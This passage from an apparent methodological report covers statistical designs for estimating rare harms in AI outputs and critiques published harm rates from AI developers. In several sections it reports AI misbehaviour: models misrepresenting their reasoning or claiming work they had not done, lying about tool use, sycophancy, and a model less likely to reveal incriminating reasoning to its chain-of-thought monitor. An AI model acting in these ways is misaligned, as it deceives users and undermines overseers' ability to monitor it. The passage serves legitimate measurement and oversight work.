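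The squared correlation is low in the whole stream because, for a rare harm, it roughly equals the sensitivity multiplied by the confirmation rate. If a monitor catches nearly all harms but nine in ten of its flags are wrong, the squared correlation cannot be much above 0.1. When a harm is very rare, applying PPI to a random sample of the stream would therefore help little, but applying it to the flags can help a lot because harm is much more common there.

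### Which method is most precise

The next table compares the methods on the 20,000 flags. Each method has 1,000 human labels and the judge described above. As before, the table omits the finite-population correction.

| Method | Standard error, in true cases |
|---|---|
| Human labels on a simple random sample | 186 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction of the judge's labels | 161 |
| Original PPI | 138 |
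| PPI++ with the best weight | 122 |
| Sampling by the judge's verdict, with Neyman allocation | 99 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction works very poorly for the whole stream, but among the flags it gives a better estimate than human labels alone, because 9.6% of the flags are true cases. PPI does better still. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI always beats the correction in large samples if the judge is imperfect but better than guessing, and people label a random sample of the same population.

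They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two AI answers. They used three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes each, and treated a random tenth of the votes as the human-labelled sample. In some cases, intervals based on the judges' raw labels never contained the true share of votes. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always did, but only because they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. The original PPI intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30.

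A judge that seems accurate may still save no human labels. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers to exam questions. The Rogan-Gladen correction needed fewer human labels than a simple random sample in only 6 of the 56 pairs, and in none when the questions included images. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting for its errors would take four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 had answered most questions correctly, so a judge could look accurate by accepting nearly everything. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes and found none that beat human labels, although GPT-4.1-mini did so on an easier set of comparisons.

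These results apply to the Rogan-Gladen correction. In a large sample, PPI++ with the best weight should do no worse than human labels alone, because the weight on the automated labels can be zero. With few human labels, the analyst may choose a poor weight. Arawjo's software does not report a corrected result based on fewer than 15 human labels.

When labels are scarce, Shen and colleagues propose estimating the prevalence, sensitivity and false positive rate together by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable. They limit the sensitivity and false positive rate to ranges that are plausible given the human-labelled sample, which reduces the variance but can introduce a small bias. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with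 methods that did not use strata. A version with strata based on the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The advantage is largest in small samples, since more labels reduce the variance of every method but might not remove the bias.

Most of these experiments involve outcomes much more common than the company's harm. The simulations by Chen and colleagues covered prevalences from 10% to 90%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a way for reviewers to check the interval after each label and stop once it is narrow enough. On news headlines, the method needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best existing method, but 55% of the headlines were misinformation. The results are a reasonable guide to what a judge could do among the company's flags, but a poor guide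 for the whole stream, where the harm is rare.

### A three-step design

The most precise method in the table suggests a simple way to combine a monitor, a model judge and human reviewers:

1. The monitor reads all 10,000,000 outputs and flags 20,000.
2. The model judge reads every flag and calls it harmful or harmless.
3. People verify a random sample of the flags in each group, and the company weights the results by the size of the group.

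| Judge's verdict | Flags | Reviews | Expected confirmations | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,400 | 350 | 245 | 1,680 |
| Harmless | 17,600 | 650 | 9 | 240 |
| All | 20,000 | 1,000 | 254 | 1,920 |

Reviewing 650 of the flags that the judge cleared is worthwhile, even though reviewers expect to confirm harm in only nine. The judge cleared so many flags that they include 240 true cases, an eighth of the total, and they contribute most of the uncertainty. If people checked only the flags that the judge called harmful, the company would miss those cases and could not tell how many it had missed.

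The standard error is 99, compared with 126 for the best allocation based on the monitor's three score bands. The company would need about 1,600 reviews to get the same precision from the score bands. The judge therefore saves money if its 20,000 readings cost less than 600 human reviews, which they probably do. Having it read the whole stream would cost 500 times as much as those readings.

The judge only sorts the flags, so its mistakes do not bias the estimate, just as poor monitor scores do not. Pinterest's system instead calculates prevalence from its language model's own labels, and people check the model's accuracy on a subsample. Dobi and colleagues report that this is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much, which makes daily measurement possible. But the model's false positives directly affect the estimate. When the figure rises suddenly, the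 team reruns the labelling on the same items and sends the most influential positive labels to experts.

The company could make its estimate more precise by recording the judge's confidence in each label. Suppose the 17,600 flags that the judge called harmless include 2,600 labelled with low confidence, and these contain 190 of the 240 missed cases. Treating them as a third group would reduce the standard error from 99 to 84. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also varies each item's chance of selection within a group, giving a higher chance to items that the classifier has probably mislabelled. The grouping protects the estimate's precision if the scores used to set those chances are unreliable.

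Kim calculates smaller savings from sampling different groups at different rates. When the judge's labels explained 80% of the variance of human ratings in one group and 10% in the other, the number of human ratings needed fell by up to 12.9%. When they explained 60% and 30%, it fell by barely 2%. Kim assumes that human ratings vary equally in both groups. In the company's data, verdicts vary much more among flags that the judge labeled harmful than among the rest, so the three-step design needs about a third fewer reviews than PPI++ on a simple random sample.

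The company should not use the same reviews to improve the judge and to estimate the harm. Arawjo notes that evaluation tools rarely separate the data used to adjust a judge from the data used to test it. Suppose the company rewrote the judge's prompt until it caught the nine missed cases in the sample, then sorted the flags again and reused the old verdicts. The sample would contain no missed cases among the flags called harmless, so the company would estimate that there were none, although most of the other 231 missed cases might still be among those flags. After changing the judge, the company should draw a new random sample from the new groups.

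## When human reviewers are wrong

So far, whenever reviewers confirmed a flag, the company counted a true case. Real reviewers get tired, skim long conversations and misunderstand definitions, so they sometimes confirm harmless outputs and reject harmful ones. If they wrongly confirm a share *e* of the harmless flags in a stratum and overlook a share *m* of the true cases, the estimate for that stratum centres on

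(1 − m) × T_h + e × (N_h − T_h)

where T_h is the number of true cases and N_h the number of flags. Overlooking 10% of true cases lowers the estimate by 10% of T_h in any stratum. The effect of false confirmations depends on how many harmless outputs there are for each harmful one.

| Outputs | True cases | False cases added if *e* is 1% | Value of *e* that adds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring flags | 1,200 | 8 | 15% |
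| Medium-scoring flags | 600 | 54 | 1.1% |
| Low-scoring flags | 120 | 119 | 0.1% |
| Unflagged outputs | 80 | 99,799 | 0.00008% |

A 1% error rate doubles the estimate for the low stratum but adds only 181 cases, or about 9%, to the total for all flags. Reviews must be more accurate in strata where the harm is rarer. Among the unflagged outputs, even a 0.1% error rate would create about 10,000 false cases, five times the number of harmful outputs in the whole stream. A confirmation there would be about 125 times as likely to be a mistake as a real missed case, so the company should check it carefully before multiplying it by 9,980.

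The two kinds of mistake can cancel out. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of harmless flags and overlooked 10% of true cases, the company would estimate 1,909 true cases among its flags, close to the actual 1,920. But if the true cases then halved to 960 and the false flags stayed the same, the estimate would be 9% too high.

### Second reviews and majority votes

The remedy that takes the least work is to have a second person review every confirmed output. For the next table, we assume that each reviewer has the error rates above and that reviewers make mistakes independently.

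| Rule for counting a true case | Reviews needed | True cases counted | False cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer confirms | 1,000 | 1,728 | 181 |
| A second reviewer also confirms | 1,148 | 1,555 | 2 |
| Two of three reviewers confirm | 2,045 | 1,866 | 5 |

With 148 extra reviews, the second reviewer removes nearly all the false cases. But the estimate falls to 1,557, because the second reviewer also rejects some true cases and never sees the ones the first reviewer missed. A majority vote reduces both false and missed cases but roughly doubles the work, even if a third reviewer reads only the outputs the first two disagree on.

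Pinterest has compared single reviews with majority votes on content that experts had labelled. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) report that for adult content, taking the majority of three reviews raised recall by 4.0 percentage points and lowered the false positive rate by 2.8 points. In two other tests, Dobi and colleagues found that recall rose by 3.3 and 2.8 points and the false positive rate fell by 1.9 and 1.3 points.

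Pinterest published only these differences, but a rate cannot fall by more than its starting value, so single reviewers must have wrongly confirmed at least 1.3% of the harmless items in every test. At that rate, they would add 154 false cases to the company's low stratum, more than the 120 true ones. Their error rate on ordinary flags may be lower, because Pinterest deliberately includes difficult cases in its expert-labelled sets.

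### Mistakes that reviewers share

Majority voting works when reviewers make mistakes on different outputs. Suppose instead that 60 of the 11,880 harmless flags in the low stratum are stories that every reviewer wrongly thinks the definition covers, and that each reviewer also independently misjudges 0.5% of the others. One reviewer would produce about 119 false cases, a majority of three about 61, and a majority of five about 60. Adding more votes would never remove the 60 shared mistakes, and reviewers would agree perfectly about them.

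Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, found shared mistakes of this kind. They gave human annotators and language models the same definitions, including one of more than 300 lines for harassment, and compared their labels for 392 test conversations. In 91 cases, the majority of three annotators disagreed with the majority of three models about the user's intent. The annotators often missed true cases of nonviolent crime because they filed the conversation only under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm. They also created false positives by flagging death threats with no identifiable target without working through the written rules. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco and argue for replacing human labels with AI ones, so an independent reading of the 91 cases would be useful.

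A company can tell shared mistakes from random slips by measuring how often reviewers agree with each other and how often they match expert answers. Tian and colleagues explain that high agreement with low accuracy suggests reviewers share a misunderstanding and need retraining on the relevant rule. Low agreement suggests that the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed.

### How often reviewers disagree

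When nearly every flag is false, two reviewers will usually agree even if they are poor at recognising harm. Cohen's κ adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The κ statistic equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, but it also depends on how rare the harm is. Two reviewers with the error rates in the previous table would agree on 88% of high-scoring flags, with a κ of 0.77. They would agree on 98% of low-scoring flags, but κ would be only 0.42. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which scientists agreed on the correctness of 84.7% of comments from human-written peer reviews, but κ was 0.12. A company should therefore publish both the agreement rate and κ, along with the share of outputs that each reviewer confirmed.

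Agreement tends to be higher on narrow questions. For *When Patients Cut In* (2026), two annotators judged how a medical chatbot handled interruptions. They agreed in all 60 trials on one narrow question, but in only 55 on a question that required deciding how strictly to apply a threshold. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), annotators who had passed a screening test labelled harmful behaviour in AI models' written reasoning, and their two groups had κ values of 0.74 and 0.80. For *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), two researchers labelled 600 turns of conversation between AI companions and vulnerable users, with a κ of 0.66 under strict scoring and 0.81 under lenient. Agreement was much lower in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), where annotators answering yes-or-no questions about how one AI agent had influenced another agreed 68% of the time, with a κ of 0.27.

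Many disagreements between reviewers are about how the harm is defined. In *Four Bridges* (2026), three annotators classified deception by AI agents in 24 runs of a game, and two rules accounted for most of their disagreement. One covered whether a deceptive act still counts if the agent later discloses more. The written rules said it does, but the annotators applied them differently. Reviewers also disagree more about broad categories than narrow ones. Berlin and Swanda's three annotators were not unanimous on 2% of conversations for hate speech, 4% for harassment and 30% for nonviolent crime.

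*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a κ of 0.55 on whether 225 prompts were safe or harmful. The researchers had deliberately chosen borderline prompts. Annotators who disagreed usually differed by only one step on a four-point scale, but one step in the middle of the scale changes the verdict from safe to harmful.

In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model's response was desirable. If every response has one right verdict, each disagreement between two clinicians contains exactly one mistake, so their average error rate must be at least 11.5% to 14.5%, and higher if they ever made the same mistake. The clinicians were judging the quality of responses, not whether a user showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, so these figures can't be used to correct OpenAI's prevalence estimates.

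### Experts, seeded items and hidden scores

An expert who knows the definition well can settle disputed verdicts, but usually has time for only a few. *Assessor error in stratified evaluation* (Webber, Oard and colleagues, 2010) proposes having an expert check a random sample of the first reviews and using the results to correct for reviewers' errors. This is another two-phase design, in which the expert checks the reviewers as the reviewers check the monitor. If reviewers confirmed 10 of 500 low-scoring flags and the expert upheld 5 of the 10, the estimate for that stratum would fall from 240 to 120.

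Checking the rejected flags takes much more of the expert's time. If the expert read 50 of the 490 rejections and found no harm, the rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three, or about 700 overlooked cases in the stratum. The method also assumes the expert is right, so it cannot reveal the expert's mistakes. But adjudication can improve the definition of harm as well as the count. Experts at Pinterest study the widely viewed positives that keep recurring in the samples, and Dobi and colleagues describe using the ambiguous ones to clarify the policy.

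*Seeded items* are an easier way to measure how many true cases reviewers overlook. The company hides outputs with known answers among the ordinary ones and excludes them from the harm estimate. If reviewers confirm 90 of 100 harmful seeds, they probably catch between 83% and 94% of similar outputs. Harmless seeds are less practical for measuring wrong confirmations than rechecking the confirmations, which takes far less work. To show that reviewers wrongly confirm fewer than 0.1% of harmless flags, the company would need them to review about 3,000 harmless seeds without a mistake, three times its whole review budget.

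Seeds give the right error rates only if they are as difficult as real outputs and reviewers cannot recognise them. Pinterest's expert-labelled set would not meet the first condition, because its system selects unusual items more often to cover more kinds of content. Dobi and colleagues warn that a test set chosen for convenience can misstate a language model's error rates if the model makes more mistakes on risky or widely viewed items. They draw their validation items from the same random sample they use for the estimate, which would also be sensible when checking human reviewers.

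Reviewers should not see the monitor's score, since it could influence their verdicts. Suppose seeing high scores led them to confirm 10% of the harmless flags in the high stratum instead of 1%. They would add 80 false cases instead of 8. If seeing low scores also led them to overlook a third of the 120 true cases in the low stratum, they would miss 40. Both errors would make the monitor look more accurate than it is. The company should also shuffle outputs from all the strata together, so that an output's place in the queue doesn't reveal its score.

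Reviewers should not see one another's verdicts either, or a second review will not be independent. *Are you an AI?* (2026), a study of crisis counselling, hid the counsellor's identity and the other annotators' labels from each annotator, and had a separate adjudicator review some of the conversations. Hiding this information removes one source of shared error, but reviewers can still misread the definition in the same way.

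### Estimating errors without known answers

*Latent-class models* estimate reviewers' error rates without an expert or seeded items. They treat the true status of each output as unknown and find the prevalence and error rates that best fit the reviewers' verdicts. For example, a reviewer who often confirms outputs that the others reject gets a higher estimated false positive rate. Dawid and Skene published a well-known version in 1979. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) describes software that fits this model and estimates a separate table of error rates for each reviewer.

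The basic model needs at least three reviewers. Two reviewers can produce four patterns of verdicts, but the shares of these patterns add up to 1, so only three are independent. The model has five unknowns: the prevalence and each reviewer's sensitivity and false positive rate. With a third reviewer, there are seven independent shares and seven unknowns, which is just enough.

This calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently of one another, both among harmful outputs and among harmless ones. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that this assumption often fails for medical tests because different tests may measure the same substance or all miss mild cases. It also fails when reviewers misread outputs in the same way. All three would confirm the 60 misunderstood stories in the low stratum, so the model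 would tend to count them as true cases and underestimate the reviewers' error rates.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tested the assumption on repeated judgments by language models. The standard model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the false positive rate never contained the value based on human labels. One model's repeated answers are probably more alike than the verdicts of different people, so human reviewers might cause a smaller error. A version that allows for correlation did much better on balanced data, where its intervals for the prevalence and the false positive rate contained the right value 90% of the time. But it generally needs at least five ratings per item.

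Rare harms make the problem worse. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, found in simulations that these models can give severely biased estimates of prevalence and sensitivity in small samples. The bias was most worrying when the disease was rare, and agreement between different latent-class models did not show that their estimates were reliable. Still, using the models can be better than ignoring error. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence did much less damage than treating an imperfect test as perfect. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) studies an alternative that adds terms for pairs of tests whose results are related.

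The company could combine a latent-class model with expert verdicts on a random subset of outputs. In tests on language models, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found that a labelled subset improved the prevalence estimate even when the judge was poor at telling positive items from negative ones, but that the subset did not make the classification of individual items more accurate.

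## Published harm rates for deployed AI systems

OpenAI and Anthropic have published estimates of how often their models misbehave in real use. Many of these estimates appear in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. To judge such a figure, a reader needs to know what the monitor flagged, how the developer drew the sample, who verified the flags, whether anyone checked the unflagged traffic, and how wide the uncertainty interval is. Most published figures are counts of what a language model flagged, with only limited human checking.

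### Deception by o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often a monitor flagged deception in a large set of conversations representative of real traffic. The monitor checked the conversations, including each model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes before answering). A response counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for instance by reporting work the model had not done. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses by o3, an older model, and 2.1% of responses by the reasoning version of GPT-5. Some of the flagged cases were minor.

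OpenAI used an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations to estimate the monitor's precision (confirmation rate) at 81% and its recall (sensitivity) at 84%. The card doesn't say how many conversations the dataset contained, how OpenAI chose them or who labelled them, and it gives no confidence intervals.

A reader might multiply each flag rate by 81% and divide by 84%, which gives true rates of 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5. But if the monitor has the same sensitivity and false positive rate for both models, its precision must be lower for GPT-5, because deception is rarer there. Suppose the 81% is right for o3. Then 0.91% of o3's responses are false flags, which is 0.96% of its honest responses. Applying that false positive rate to GPT-5 gives

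(2.1% − 0.96%) ÷ (84% − 0.96%) ≈ 1.4%

and a precision of about 55%. The next table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates. The 81% is right for GPT-5 in the top row and for o3 in the middle row.

| Assumed false positive rate | True rate, o3 | True rate, GPT-5 | Precision, o3 | Precision, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 92% | 81% |
| 0.96% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 81% | 55% |
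| 1.50% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 70% | 29% |

This is an illustration, not a correction of OpenAI's figures. The card does not give the false positive rate, which could also differ between the models. If the rate is the same for both, the flags understate GPT-5's improvement. Flags fell by 56%, while the true rate fell by 61% in the top row and 70% in the middle row.

The 81% precision may not be right for either model. If half the conversations in the internal dataset were deceptive, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% would imply a false positive rate of about 20%. The monitor flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, so its false positive rate there can't be much higher than 2.1%. OpenAI could have measured each model's precision by having people read 300 of its flags, chosen at random. If the precision for GPT-5 were 55%, the 95% interval would run from about 49% to 61%, which would rule out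 81%.

The card also reports that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too readily, fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones when GPT-5's main model replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI calls this measurement preliminary. It used a random sample of responses from live traffic, which is the right sampling method, but the card gives only the relative change, so readers can't tell whether sycophancy fell from 10% of responses to about 3% or from 1% to about 0.3%.

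OpenAI compared its automated grader for factual errors with people. They agreed on whether a claim was correct 75% of the time, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people had. Inspecting disagreements would not reveal errors that both had missed.

### Users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some users more than once.

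OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. In a footnote, it explains that finding a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives. The post includes no precision, recall or interval for the estimates, and no count of the conversations the system analyzed. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses, but the post doesn't describe anyone checking the flags behind the prevalence figures.

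False positives can distort a count of users much more than a count of messages. Suppose 100,000 people each send 50 messages a week, and the system flags 500 of the 5,000,000 messages, or 0.01%. Of the flagged messages, 450 come from 20 people in real distress, and the remaining 50 are false positives from 50 other people. Then 90% of the flags are correct. But if one flagged message is enough to count a user, the system counts 70 people, or 0.07%, and only 20 of them are in distress. The example is invented, but its two rates match those OpenAI published for psychosis and mania. OpenAI would need to verify a random sample of flagged users, as well as flagged messages, to find out whether something similar happened.

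### Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand moral judgments or personal decisions over to the chatbot. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe".

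Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion, such as confirming a user's delusions, in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief or acted on it appeared in 0.048%, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. They consider this second rate a lower bound, because someone who later regrets following the chatbot's advice may never return to say so. More careful review would not find these cases, because the evidence isn't in the conversation.

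The intervals cover sampling error, which is small in a study of this size. The interval for the 0.076% figure is about 0.072% to 0.081%. The screening step can introduce a larger error, because it missed just over 10% of the conversations with any moderate or severe problem. If it missed 10% of the severe reality distortion cases, the true figure would be about 0.084%, which is outside that interval. It may have missed fewer of them, since severe cases are probably easier to recognise.

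More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is reassuring about the scale as a whole, but Opus could still have rated some moderate cases as severe. If people would have called a quarter of the cases Opus rated severe moderate instead, the severe rate would fall from 0.076% to 0.057%. To estimate that rate accurately, reviewers would need to check a random sample of the conversations rated severe and another of those rated moderate.

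Privacy makes that harder. The researchers used a tool that summarises groups of conversations, and nobody viewed user data without permission. If reviewers can read only the conversations that users have agreed to share, those conversations may differ from the rest, so verdicts may not be missing at random.

Conversation topic would be a good variable to stratify by. Moderate or severe problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software, which make up about 40% of traffic. If five percentage points of traffic moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.35 points even if the model did not change. A similar shift could affect the study's finding that problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That finding comes from conversations that users chose to give feedback on,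 and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

### Forecasting harm before release

OpenAI has also tried to estimate a model's harm rate before anyone uses it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which OpenAI published in June 2026:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that point.
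2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have a language model grade each new response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and use the resulting rates as the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses. "Calculator hacking" means that the model used the browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

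| Misbehaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly forecast that lying about tools would roughly triple, but its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The researchers finalized these forecasts before looking at the results, although they had revised the method after GPT-5.4's release.

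The simulation had more trouble beating the simple assumption that rates would not change. It was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful for predicting large changes. Over three releases, the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

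Sampling error explains little of the gap between the forecast and observed rates. With about 700,000 conversations, the 95% interval for the observed harassment rate is roughly 58 to 69 per 100,000, well above the forecast of 36.5. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own users' messages, they found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live system. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

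An automated grader also produced the "observed" rates, so the comparison cannot reveal mistakes that the grader makes in both the simulation and real use. If it wrongly flagged 30 harmless responses per 100,000 as harassment in both settings, removing them would lower the forecast to 6.5 and the observed rate to 33.4, and the forecast would be too low by a factor of five instead of 1.7. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but the paper does not give their false positive rates in live traffic.

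The sample also covers only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from developers who build on OpenAI's models. People who want to hide a harmful request may prefer a temporary chat, so the harm rate in those chats could be different.

Outside researchers can roughly check a developer's figures by applying a version of the method to WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

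### Two harassment forecasts

OpenAI had already begun publishing such forecasts in its system cards. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) predicted that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would block some violations. The later paper reported 63.4 per 100,000, but the two figures may come from different graders or samples.

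For the next model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast that about 0.056% of outputs, or 56 per 100,000, would be marked as potentially violating the same policy. This is lower than the 63.4 per 100,000 observed for GPT-5.4, but it is weak evidence of improvement because both forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low. If the new forecast is too low by a factor in the same range, the actual rate of marked outputs would be between 76 and 97 per 100,000. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.5 card that the method is still experimental and that some estimates have significant biases.

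The same card reports that GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers 17.8% of the time on harassment prompts that OpenAI had chosen because earlier models handled them badly. This is more than 300 times the rate forecast for ordinary traffic. OpenAI states that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use, but a reader could easily confuse the two figures. The GPT-5 card shows a similar gap for o3, whose deception rate was 47% on coding tasks that OpenAI had made partly or wholly impossible, while the monitor flagged 4.8% of its responses in ordinary traffic.

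Results on difficult prompts can also move in the opposite direction from harm in real use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, unsafe answers to difficult prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but Williams and colleagues found that disallowed sexual content in real use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. The simulation also wrongly predicted a fall. A change in a test score can have little to do with the amount of harm in real use, as when the translation requests lowered GPT-5.5's score for hate.

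### Coding agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI applies a similar method to AI agents that write code for its staff. During testing, a second model simulates the responses of outside tools, so the agent cannot damage real systems. OpenAI's coding monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. In the tests for the GPT-5.5 card, 0.01% of runs received a score of 3 for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and none received a 4.

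Estimating such a low rate precisely takes a very large sample. If OpenAI had tested 50,000 runs of each model, 0.01% would be five runs, and the 95% interval would extend from about 0.003% to 0.023%. Two models with the same observed rate could then have true rates that differ severalfold.

The 0.01% may also leave out unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. To test this, OpenAI removed one category at a time from the monitor's instructions and had it regrade known examples of that category. Of the examples previously graded 3, the monitor still graded 95% at 2 or higher, but it graded fewer than half at 3. If it does as badly on a new kind of severe misbehaviour, counting only runs graded 3 or higher would miss more than half of the cases. Human reviewers would miss them too, because they mainly read runs with those grades. OpenAI is developing further checks on lower-graded runs that look unusual.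 Drawing a random sample of runs graded 1 and 2 would also help OpenAI estimate how many cases the threshold misses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags at grade 3 or above. Both models were tested on matched tasks, so differences in what users asked for don't explain the fall. How convincing the fall is depends on the number of flags, because chance could easily produce a drop from five flags to two but would be unlikely to produce one from 54 to 25.

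The comparison also assumes that the monitor catches the same share of misbehaviour by both models. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so the monitor may miss a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour. If it caught 80% of Sol's cases and 60% of Astra's, and every flag were correct, the real reduction would be 37% instead of 53%. False flags could instead make the real reduction larger than 53%. For example, if Astra had 47 flags for every 100 of Sol's, and 30 flags for each model were false, the true cases would fall from 70 to 17, or by 76%. To check for both problems, OpenAI would need to verify random samples of flagged and unflagged runs from each model.

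### Which figures meet the design

The table compares the main published rates with a two-phase design, in which people verify a random sample of both flagged and unflagged events.

| Published rate | Sample | Human verification | Check for missed cases | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by GPT-5, 2.1% | Representative conversations | Separate internal dataset, labellers not stated | Recall on the same dataset | None stated |
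| ChatGPT users in distress, 0.07% and 0.15% | Not described | None described for these rates | None described | None stated |
| Severe reality distortion, Claude, 0.076% | Random, 1.5 million conversations | Human labels on an evaluation set | Screening step tested | Sampling error only |
| Harassment by GPT-5.4, 0.063% | Random, about 700,000 conversations | Graders validated for earlier reports | Grader's recall not given | Sampling error only |
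| Severe misbehaviour by GPT-5.5 coding agents, 0.01% | Simulated internal runs | People reviewed groups of flags | Recall on labelled runs | None stated |

None of these rates fully follows the design. The Claude and GPT-5.4 figures come closest because they are based on large random samples and include estimates of sampling error, but they rely on a language model's labels without using human verdicts to correct them. Pinterest's system also reports a model's labels, but people check a subsample from the same traffic.

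The GPT-5 deception rates are weakly supported because their precision was measured on a dataset with an unknown mix of cases. The coding rate has better evidence about missed cases, but the system card does not report a rate corrected using its human reviews. OpenAI has not published enough to tell whether the distress figures are accurate or most of the users counted are false positives.

Bringing the GPT-5.4 figures closer to the design would take fairly little work. At the published rates, the graders flagged about 10,000 responses across the 20 categories. Reviewers could estimate a confirmation rate for every category by reading 100 random flags in each, or all of them where there were fewer than 100, which comes to about 1,600 reviews. Finding out what the graders missed would take far more work. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged responses and found no harassment, the upper limit on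 the rate of missed harassment would still be 0.3%, nearly five times the published harassment rate. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as future work for very rare failures.
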